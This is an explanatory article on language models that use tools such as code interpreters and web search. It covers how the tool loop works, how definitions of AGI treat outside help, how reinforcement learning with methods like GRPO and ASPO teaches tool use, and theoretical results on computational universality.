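# Language models with code execution, web search and mathematical software as a route to general intelligence

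## What is a language model with tools, and what would count as general intelligence?

A language model is a neural network that continues a passage of text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built around a language model, but they also include other software, such as a web search engine, a program that runs code, and sometimes an algebra system or a program that checks proofs. These tools do things that language models do badly, and the combination can solve problems that the model can't solve alone. Some researchers see this combination as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Whether they are right depends partly on measured results and partly on the definition of AGI, because competing definitions differ in how they treat help from outside the model.

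### The language model on its own

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. At each step, the model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The weights stay fixed after training. Everything specific to the task, such as the question, any attached documents and the answer so far, has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once.

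A language model in use stores information only in its weights and its context window. The weights hold a great deal but do not change during use. New information goes into the context window, which is finite and starts empty in each new session. Most of what a model without tools lacks follows from these limits.

Current facts are the simplest case. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers train models on static datasets, so a model's knowledge stops at some date. A model also lacks the contents of a company's private files, which were never in its training data. When a model lacks a relevant fact, it often produces a plausible but false answer, known as a hallucination. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of some 220 papers, lists hallucination, stale knowledge and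 finite context as the structural limits of language models. Hallucination rates vary a good deal between developers. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, without internet access, hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often.

Language models also have difficulty with exact computation. A calculator follows a procedure that gives the right digit every time, whereas a language model predicts digits the way it predicts words and has many chances to make a mistake in a long calculation. If each of 100 steps had a 0.99 probability of being right, independently of the others, the whole calculation would be right only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Real errors are not independent, and models sometimes catch their own, so the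 figure only illustrates how small error rates build up. The weakness has largely gone for short sums. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, already got full marks without tools on an arithmetic test with numbers of up to five digits.

Another gap is lasting memory. Conversations don't change the model's weights, so a correction a user makes in one conversation has no effect on the next unless another program stores it and puts it back into the context. Khoja and Hiscott call this a kind of "amnesia", and it is the only gap they examine that they think ordinary engineering will not be enough to close.

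### The tool loop

A tool is a program outside the language model that the model can call by outputting text. The model can only output tokens, so it cannot open a web page or execute code itself. A second program, the harness (many sources say "scaffold"), recognises some of those tokens as a tool call, runs the tool, and determines which text the model receives next.

Suppose a user asks by what percentage a town's population grew between its last two censuses. The town and figures are invented, but the sequence of steps is typical.

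1. The harness puts the question into the context window, together with a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the form its input must take.
2. The model continues the text. Instead of an answer it produces a tool call, a line in the agreed format that names the search engine and gives the query "town population last two censuses".
3. The harness recognises the format, halts the model, sends the query to the search engine and appends the result to the context: 48,317 inhabitants at the earlier census and 53,962 at the later one.
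4. The harness runs the model again on the longer text. The model now outputs a call to a code interpreter with the expression (53,962 − 48,317) ÷ 48,317 × 100.
5. The interpreter returns 11.683, and the harness appends that too.
6. On its third run the model writes that the town grew by about 11.7%. This output contains no tool call, so the harness shows it to the user and the loop ends.

The division itself was very unlikely to go wrong here, but the model still had to write a sensible query, pick the right two numbers out of the search result and set up the right formula. A mistake at any of those steps, or an outdated web page, would have produced a precise but wrong answer. The tool result is also added to the context window as text, so the model may misread or ignore it, and after hundreds of calls the accumulated results may no longer fit.

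The harness can cap the number of tool calls, cut a long search result to its first paragraphs, return an error message when a call is malformed, or require human approval before running anything. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two different harnesses.

### Compound systems

A language model with tools is one kind of "compound AI system", a term that, according to Chen and colleagues, first appeared in an article by Zaharia and colleagues on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research blog. Such a system tackles a task with several interacting components, which may be repeated calls to a model, retrievers (programs that fetch relevant documents) or external tools. A model on its own is only a statistical predictor of the next token. Chen and colleagues write a compound system as a function f(L, C, D) of its language models L, its other components C and the design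 D that connects them. A benchmark score for such a system therefore reflects all three.

Zaharia and colleagues collected examples that show how wide the category is. AlphaCode 2, a Google system for programming contests, generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, then ran, filtered and scored them. It performed at the 85th percentile of human contestants. AlphaGeometry paired a language model that suggested constructions for a geometry problem with a symbolic engine that worked out and checked what followed from them. It scored between a silver and a gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A compound system can also work without an external tool. For MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across many subjects, Google sampled 32 reasoned answers from its Gemini model and returned the most common choice if enough of them agreed. Gemini scored 90.04% in this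 way and 83.7% when it answered once after five worked examples. Both scores came from the same model, so the gain of about six points came from how it was used, though the prompts differed as well as the number of samples.

These designs differ in what controls the sequence of steps. AlphaCode 2 used conventional code to fix the order of operations in advance. In ChatGPT Plus, which by early 2024 offered a web browser, a code interpreter and an image generator, the model's output determined when to call each tool and with what input. The tool loop follows this second pattern, which is more interesting for the question of general intelligence because nobody has to foresee the steps a new task will require.

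Zaharia and colleagues use a hypothetical example to argue that sampling more from an existing model can improve results more than training a better one. Suppose a model solves 30% of programming contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. Sampling many programs from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. AlphaCode lends these numbers some support, but the argument depends on having a quick test that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Programming contests provide such a test. Without one, extra samples mostly add to what someone has to read.

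The main elements of the tool loop came together in under two years. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by issuing commands to a text-based web browser. In May 2022 AI21 Labs described MRKL, a design in which a router sends each query to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a database or a language model. ReAct, which researchers at Princeton and Google published in October 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up in Wikipedia. In February 2023 Meta followed with Toolformer, a model that learned when a tool was worth using, largely from its own trial calls. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, including a browser and a code interpreter, which brought tool use from research papers into a mass product.

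### Three yardsticks for general intelligence

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to different definitions of it. Three definitions matter most for systems with tools. One is based on the range of human cognitive abilities, another on how efficiently a system learns something new, and the third on economically valuable work.

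*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. An AI counts as AGI once it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth ("versatility") and depth ("proficiency") of its cognitive abilities. To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results. They derived ten broad abilities from it, weighted each at 10%, and divided each into narrower skills with their own tests and pass marks. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

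| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are only one possible way to calculate the total score. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, because a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would still be badly impaired. The pass marks also make near misses indistinguishable from clear failures. A model earns the four points for avoiding hallucination only if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of SimpleQA questions, so a model at 6% would score the same zero as one at 60%.

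Hendrycks and colleagues' rules on tools vary by item. They disable tools for commonsense, arithmetic, working memory for text, long-term memory storage and the hallucination test. They enable search for current affairs, which is worth a single point. For many other items, they specify only whether the test uses text, images or sound. They ban tools because they want to measure underlying abilities, and they regard search and very long contexts as workarounds that can hide a missing ability.

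The items that explicitly ban tools carry 20 points in all. GPT-5 already earned all 6 points for commonsense, arithmetic and working memory for text, but none of the 14 for memory storage and hallucination. If tools were allowed on those items and solved them completely, GPT-5 would score 71%. Most of its remaining deficit was in vision, hearing, speed, and working memory for images and sound, where a search engine or a calculator is of little obvious use.

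No score for a 2026 model appears to have been published. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave only the two original totals, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used figures from the original table. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, had estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that the newest models had made him more confident of this forecast, but he gave no new score. OpenAI has since replaced the model that scored 57%, so that score does not show the present state of the field.

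François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, rejects the idea that a list of abilities can measure intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) summarises his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at novel tasks. On this view, a program that plays good chess after fifty games is more intelligent than one that needs fifty million to reach the same strength. The organisation ARC Prize runs the benchmarks, which apply this definition. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it tests the common core of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

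Chollet's definition discounts knowledge and practice that a system had before the test began, but it has no specific rule about tools. On this view, a general-purpose code interpreter barely distorts the measurement, whereas a solver that engineers wrote for the games in the test would supply skill in advance. Many harnesses fall between these cases, so each benchmark needs rules on how much outside help is fair. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness changes the score considerably.

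The third yardstick comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It sets no condition about tools, which is reasonable because human workers use computers, reference books and calculators all day. A compound system therefore counts as a whole. Autonomy is the demanding requirement. The news article *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5, its chief executive Sam Altman called it a significant step towards AGI but said it was still missing "many things quite important", such as the ability to keep learning after launch. Lasting memory therefore matters on the economic yardstick too, if only because most jobs require it.

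Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic definitions because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. This is a problem for a profit threshold, such as the $100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. The objection is weaker against OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, something the iPhone cannot do. A more practical weakness of the charter's definition is that there is no agreed test for "most economically valuable work", so evidence has to be pieced together from various benchmarks and employment data.

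Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" is a graded alternative that compares a system with skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. To reach the level "competent AGI", a system must beat the median skilled adult. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of the scheme placed existing systems one level lower, at "emerging AGI".

A system can pass on one of these measures and fail on another. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on psychological profile or skill acquisition, and the result under the economic definition was inconclusive because there was too little evidence that the systems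 replace labour. He chose and scored the definitions himself, without independent raters, so his results are best treated as an illustration. The choice of definition matters for systems with tools because adding a search engine or a code interpreter can greatly improve task performance without changing the model's memory or how fast it learns.

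## How does a model learn to use a tool?

To use a tool, a model has to output a call in the right format, at a useful moment and with sensible input. Researchers first got models to do this by putting instructions and examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They then trained models on text that already contained useful calls. Since early 2025 the main method has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with access to the tool and training makes the outputs that led to correct answers more likely.

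### Examples in the prompt

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed that a few examples in the prompt could be enough to teach a model to use a tool. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, six worked solutions to questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. Each solution repeated a sequence of a thought (a sentence or two of reasoning), an action and an observation (the text the action returned). The model could search for a page and receive its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. When given a new question, it wrote its own thoughts and actions in the same format.

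Searching Wikipedia with ReAct helped PaLM on one test and slightly hurt it on another. On FEVER, which tests whether Wikipedia supports a claim, PaLM scored 60.9% with ReAct and 56.3% when it reasoned step by step without Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, it scored 27.4% with ReAct and 29.4% without Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues read 200 transcripts to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of the failures with it. But reasoning errors, which include cases where the model repeated the same thought and action in a loop, rose from 16% of failures to 47%. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful.

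*ReAct* attributed its gains to combining reasoning with acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. It found that performance on AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks, came from the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, and that even replacing words with synonyms affected the results. Smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters (weights), did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct prompts than with any of the three simpler prompts that Yao and colleagues tried. They then fine-tuned (further trained) these models on 3,000 ReAct transcripts that had ended in correct answers. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 62-billion-parameter model had with any of the prompts.

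### Toolformer and its filter

Fine-tuning needs examples, and people are slow to write them. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model produce its own. They showed GPT-J, an open 6.7-billion-parameter model, a few demonstrations of each of five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translation system and a question-answering system. GPT-J then inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text, and a program ran them all. Most of the calls were useless, so the method relied on a filter to remove them.

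The filter uses the model's prediction loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. It keeps a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the loss on the following text when the model has seen the call and its result, and τ is a margin set for each tool. L⁻ is the smaller of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The second comparison rules out cases where the wording of the query alone gives the answer away. Only the next five tokens count, with weights that fall from the first to the fifth. With natural logarithms, a margin of 1 means that the result must make those tokens about 2.7 times as probable on (geometric) average.

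One sentence in the data began "The Nile has an approximate length of". A call to the question-answering system returned 6,853 km, the figure that came next in the sentence, and this lowered the loss by 2.08. In a medical text that mentioned "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J proposed dividing 85 by 23. The answer, 3.70, raised the loss by 0.02. The filter sometimes let irrelevant results through. A web page with the headline "Catch this fast train to success!" led to a Wikipedia search that returned a passage about a 1971 hit single. The passage lowered the loss by 0.92, enough to pass a margin of 0.5.

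Schick and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the calls that passed the filter left in place. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model scored 40.4%, compared with 14.8% when they blocked its calls and 14.0% for GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. It still trailed GPT-3 on general-knowledge questions, partly because it could not rephrase a failed search. They filtered each call separately, so the training data contained no examples of one tool's output becoming another's input. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. The filter kept calls that helped predict existing text, which is only loosely related to whether a call helps solve a new problem.

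### Reinforcement learning with a live tool

A model trained on examples of tool use is limited to the patterns in those examples, and *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) notes that such models often fail to adapt their strategy to the difficulty of the task. Reinforcement learning requires no example solutions, only problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the harness runs its tool calls as in normal use. A checker then compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward, often 1 for correct and −1 for wrong. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable.

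This also avoids a technical obstacle. Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, and that calculation cannot pass through a search engine. Reinforcement learning needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model itself produced.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, applied the method to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on solutions in which they had replaced manual calculations with code and its output, a stage called the "cold start", and then used reinforcement learning with a live code interpreter. Their main test was AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American competition for strong school students, with each score averaged over 32 runs. Before this training, the model scored 26.7%. The cold start alone raised the score to 40.9%, and 400 steps of reinforcement learning raised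 it to 67.0%. A version trained without the interpreter reached only 40.0%, after 1,080 steps. Reinforcement learning also shortened the average response from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, because a few lines of code replaced long written calculations.

A model can learn to use a tool without a cold start. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) started from base models without instruction training and gave them only a prompt asking them to combine reasoning with programs. Within 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, but that was 13 of 30 problems in a single run. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) averaged 16 attempts per problem and got 37.9% for the same model.

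The same approach teaches a model to search. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave a model a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that returned three passages per query. The reward was 1 if the model's answer matched the reference exactly. Across seven question sets, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1%. The same model averaged 27.6% after reinforcement learning without search, and 30.4% when a fixed program retrieved passages once and the model had no training in using them. The training data included nothing from five of the seven sets, so the skill carried over to new questions, at least of a similar kind. The model also made more searches per question as training went on, although it was not directly rewarded for searching.

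Running tools during training slows it down. In the ToRL experiments, a training step took 118 seconds without tools, 237 seconds with one call allowed per response and 288 seconds with two. The second call added about two percentage points of accuracy. Bai and colleagues raised the limit from two calls to four during training because they found that a fixed limit led the model to develop a narrow set of habits.

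### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 means little on its own. On an easy problem almost every attempt earns it, while on a hard one it marks a rare success that is worth reinforcing. Training algorithms therefore use an "advantage", which measures how much better an attempt did than expected. The older algorithm PPO, which ReTool used, estimates the expected reward with a second neural network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, replaces that network with a comparison among several attempts at the same problem:

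advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 ÷ 0.43, about −0.58. Rewards of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If all 8 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

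For every token the model wrote in an attempt, the algorithm multiplies the attempt's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It adjusts the model to make the result as large as possible. A limit on the ratio keeps each update small. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.36 increases the result if the advantage is positive, but raising it further has no additional effect.

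Because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, a single failure among 8 attempts has an advantage of −2.65, whereas in an evenly split group every advantage is +1 or −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the attempts mostly agree. It also discusses a proposal to drop the division. This would reduce the weight of hard questions with only a few correct answers, which are arguably the most instructive. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on tool use in mathematics, still builds on the original formula.

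GRPO is simpler than PPO but can be less stable. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster at first, but that its reward collapsed during long training. Neither algorithm had consistently better final scores in their experiments.

Every step in an attempt shares one advantage, so a pointless search in a successful attempt gets the same reinforcement as the search that found the answer. Some researchers therefore reward intermediate steps as well. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue that checking only the final answer is too coarse when a model must choose among many tools and settings. Their reward compares the tool name, parameter names and parameter values in each call with those in a reference call, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This works only where someone has written the reference calls. Extra rewards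 and penalties also do not always help. When Li and colleagues deducted half a point for code that failed to run, accuracy did not improve. They suspected that the penalty encouraged the model to write code too simple to solve the problem.

### Why training ignores the tool's own words

A finished attempt contains text from both the model and its tools. In the census example from the previous section, the model wrote the search query and the search engine supplied "48,317 inhabitants". Without a correction, the algorithm would treat both as the model's output. It would train the model to produce that population figure itself after a successful attempt, and to avoid the figure after a failed one, even though it may have been accurate.

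Researchers use a mask to exclude text the model did not write from the training update. The mask is a list that marks each token the model wrote with 1 and each token the tool returned with 0, and only tokens marked 1 count toward the update. The tool's text stays in the context window, so the model still reads it and it still affects what the model writes next.

Jin and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter search model with and without the mask. It averaged 43.1% across the seven question sets with the mask and 34.3% without it, and scored higher with the mask on every set. This result covers only one model and one kind of tool, but the ReTool, ToRL and Bai teams also masked the output of their code interpreters, and all gave stability as a reason. Bai and colleagues explain that tool output differs from the model's own writing, and that the mismatch accumulates as calls become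 more frequent, until training may collapse.

### Rewarding earlier calls

Models that learn from final answers alone tend to call tools late. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, observed that their model usually did most of its reasoning in text and ran code only for the last calculation or a check. They suspected that earlier calls would let it explore a problem by experiment. They first added a small bonus to the reward for correct answers that used code early and subtracted a little for those that used it late, but training soon collapsed.

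The cause was the normalisation. Suppose 8 attempts are all correct, and the bonus changes the reward to 1.01 for the four that called the tool early and to 0.99 for the four that called it late. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the early callers have an advantage of +1 and the late callers −1, the same as if the late callers had got the answer wrong. Because every attempt is correct, subtracting the mean removes the reward for correctness, and dividing by the standard deviation scales the remaining difference of 0.01 up to 1. However small the bonus is, about half the correct answers are penalised.

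Lin and Xu's repair, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone. It first calculates the advantage from correctness and then adjusts it for correct attempts that contain code:

new advantage = A + δ × (position of first call − average position) ÷ average response length

Here A is the advantage from correctness and δ is a negative number, so an earlier call raises the result. A cap keeps the adjustment within a fraction k of A. In the more conservative of the two settings, δ was −2 and k was 0.7. Suppose the two correct attempts in the earlier example first call the tool after 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, and responses average 8,000 tokens. The adjustments are +0.5 and −0.5, which bring the advantages to about 2.23 and 1.23. The attempt with the earlier call gets the larger advantage, but both remain well above zero. If all 8 attempts are correct, A is zero, so the cap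 is zero and the adjustment disappears.

Lin and Xu tested ASPO on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with 8 attempts per training problem. On AIME 2025, the average position of the first call moved from about 4,000 tokens to 1,000, and the average number of code rounds per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Lin and Xu read samples and found no trivial code inserted just to collect the bonus. However, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from before. ASPO therefore shows that trainers can change how a model uses a tool without lowering its accuracy, but it gives little evidence that earlier and more frequent calls make the model better at mathematics.

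### Effective and wasteful use

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, identified two wasteful habits in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length in text. It often worked through a long calculation by hand before running code for it, and often redid the calculation by hand afterwards to check the result. They took 30 competition problems and inserted short hints into the model's solutions where these habits appeared, such as a remark that there was no need to doubt Python's arithmetic. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on these 30 solutions cut its token use by about 30% and left its average accuracy almost unchanged (77.8% against 77.5%).

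More recent work suggests that some checking is associated with better performance. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, compared three open models of similar size on symbolic reasoning tasks. Qwen3-8B, which scored highest at 66.5%, checked intermediate results and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its responses. It abandoned a failed approach and tried another in 44%, whereas the two weaker models did so in 9% and 7%. Another language model labelled these behaviours, and three models are too few to tell whether the behaviours or other differences explain Qwen3-8B's higher score.

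Payoungkhamdee and colleagues therefore also tried to train models to use the habits. They rewrote ReTool-style training solutions to include them and repeated both training stages. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 44.7% to 49.5% for one model and from 51.6% to 52.8% for a second. For Qwen3-8B, which already had the habits, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 65.6%. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suspect two causes. Fine-tuning, with or without the added habits, made Qwen3-8B's responses much shorter, which may have done some harm. The version with the added habits also used fewer words such as "wait" and "check", which are more common in the responses of stronger models. In the second model, the added habits shortened wrong answers, so it wasted less computation on problems it failed to solve.

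These findings are consistent if the value of a check depends on what is being checked. Python rarely gets a sum wrong, so repeating the sum by hand achieves little. But a program can run without error and still solve the wrong problem. Bai and colleagues found that such code hurts performance, while code that crashes can still lead to a correct answer because the model then has to revise its work. Similarly, the hints used by Li and Tang's team discouraged the model from rechecking Python's arithmetic but left it free to check the logic of its code.

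Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. In September 2025 the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) called reasoning with tools "a baseline feature of advanced agentic models", but the companies with the strongest models had said much less about how they trained it. Li and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how it taught o3 and o4-mini, its reasoning models of 2025, to work with a code interpreter, and that neither model's detailed reasoning was visible. With tools, the two scored 95.2% and 98.4% on AIME 2024, while the best 32-billion-parameter model with tools in the same comparison scored 77.3%. Some companies do publish their methods. ReTool came from ByteDance, and Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the work on hints. These publications show that a reward for correct answers is enough to teach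 tool use, but not how much of a proprietary model's skill comes from the same method, or which call formats and limits it was trained with. Those formats and limits matter to anyone who runs the model in a different harness.

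## What can a model do with a code interpreter that it cannot do in text alone?

A code interpreter carries out every step of a program exactly, even if there are millions of steps. A language model that works only in text has to write out the steps itself, and on a long enough task it makes a mistake or reaches its length limit. With an interpreter, the model can do long, exact computations, but it still has to write the right program. Theory explains well why an interpreter makes longer computations possible. It is harder to determine how much the interpreter helps on real problems and whether it makes the model better at reasoning.

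### Computation per token and external memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A transformer can therefore do only a limited amount of sequential computation per token, even when the token is part of a 50-digit product. Writing out intermediate steps extends this limit, because each new token adds another pass through the layers and the model can read its earlier results in the context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Merrill and Sabharwal that intermediate steps give transformers theoretical power they otherwise lack.

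The size of the context window is another limit. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, for example, there are about 10^19,247 possible full-length inputs. Because that number is finite, a lookup table could in principle replace the model. A finite automaton cannot do some tasks, such as checking whether the brackets match in a text of any length.

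Schuurmans then connected a model to an external memory and showed that the combination was computationally universal, meaning it could run any algorithm given enough time and memory. His proof used a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, and he chose a very small one with 15 states and two symbols.

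Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each state and stored the prompts in the memory. In each cycle, a simple program inserted the symbol under the head into the current prompt, ran the model, and updated the memory according to its output. In state A with a 0 under the head, for example, the model had to output instructions to write 0, move right and continue with state B. One state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 different prompts. He ran all 29 on Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, and every output was correct. Because he had set the model to always give the same output for the same prompt, checking each prompt once was enough to complete the proof.

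*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) describes this result as weaker because it relies on an outside program to pass text between the model and the memory. The paper argues that a language model can be computationally universal by generating text alone, although external memory still has practical benefits.

A system can be universal without being good at solving problems. Schuurmans wrote the program himself, and the model only had to apply a table of 29 rules, which a person could do with pencil and paper without knowing what the computation was for. Even at this, some other models failed, and he could not get reliable results from instructions with both an "if" and an "else" branch. The proof shows that suitable prompts exist for every algorithm, but someone still has to find them. Likewise, a Python interpreter is universal without any language model,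 but it solves nothing until someone writes a program.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models with a fixed-size internal memory to use an external memory or a tool that searches the context. With the search tool, the models could solve graph problems with 1,000 nodes, larger than those in their training examples.

### Two theorems about tools

Lin and Xu, whose method for encouraging earlier tool calls appeared in the previous section, also set out to prove that tools expand what a model can do. They started from a theorem by Wu and colleagues about reinforcement learning in text. Training can only reward solutions the model sometimes produces, so the model can't learn a correct solution that it has zero probability of producing. Wu and colleagues call this limit an "invisible leash".

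Lin and Xu's first theorem concerns outputs that a model can only guess. They imagine a problem whose solution requires the output of a random oracle, a black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input recurs. A model with access to the oracle calls it and reads the answer. A text-only model has to guess, so

P(solution in text) = P(solution with the tool) × 2^−m

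The guess succeeds about once in a million attempts for 20 bits and about once in 10^77 for 256 bits. Because the text-only model's chance never falls to exactly zero, Lin and Xu count a solution as within a model's reach only if its probability exceeds some small threshold.

This theorem fits a search engine better than a code interpreter. A random oracle supplies information that no amount of reasoning could produce, whereas an interpreter only computes what follows from its program and input. A text-only model could in principle do the same computation in text. The case for the interpreter therefore depends on the second theorem, which is about length.

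A model can write a loop as a program in a few dozen tokens, however often the loop runs, but working through it in text takes tokens for every step. Suppose a model with a context window of 1 million tokens has to count how many of 10 million integers pass a test. Checking them in text would take ten times the window at one token per integer, and a hundred times at a more realistic ten tokens. The program fits easily if it prints only the final count, since tool output also takes up context. Lin and Xu conclude that for any token budget, some problems are large enough that a strategy for solving them fits the budget as a program but not as text.

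Lin and Xu's wording of their theorem suggests that a single problem size works for every budget, but in their proof the size depends on the budget. At ten tokens per check, a model can check 100,000 integers in a window of 1 million tokens, so the theorem shows no advantage for the interpreter on smaller searches. A larger window raises this limit.

The theorem also compares strategies, and a problem may have more than one. To count the multiples of 7 up to 10 million, a model can divide once instead of looping, and get 1,428,571. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for counting the values of n up to 10 million for which n² + 1 is prime. The theorem covers only token counts, but running time is also a constraint. A short program that tests every subset of 100 objects would take about 40 trillion years at a billion subsets per second.

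Most importantly, both theorems assume only that the model has some probability of making the right call or writing the right program. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so often enough to be useful.

### Up to 256 attempts per problem

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a Python interpreter on 10,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and, from the olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH, the 512 hardest problems that a program could grade reliably. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. At high k, this roughly measures how many problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it solves them.

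| Test | k | Text only (%) | With interpreter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 1 | 35.9 | 51.3 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 256 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

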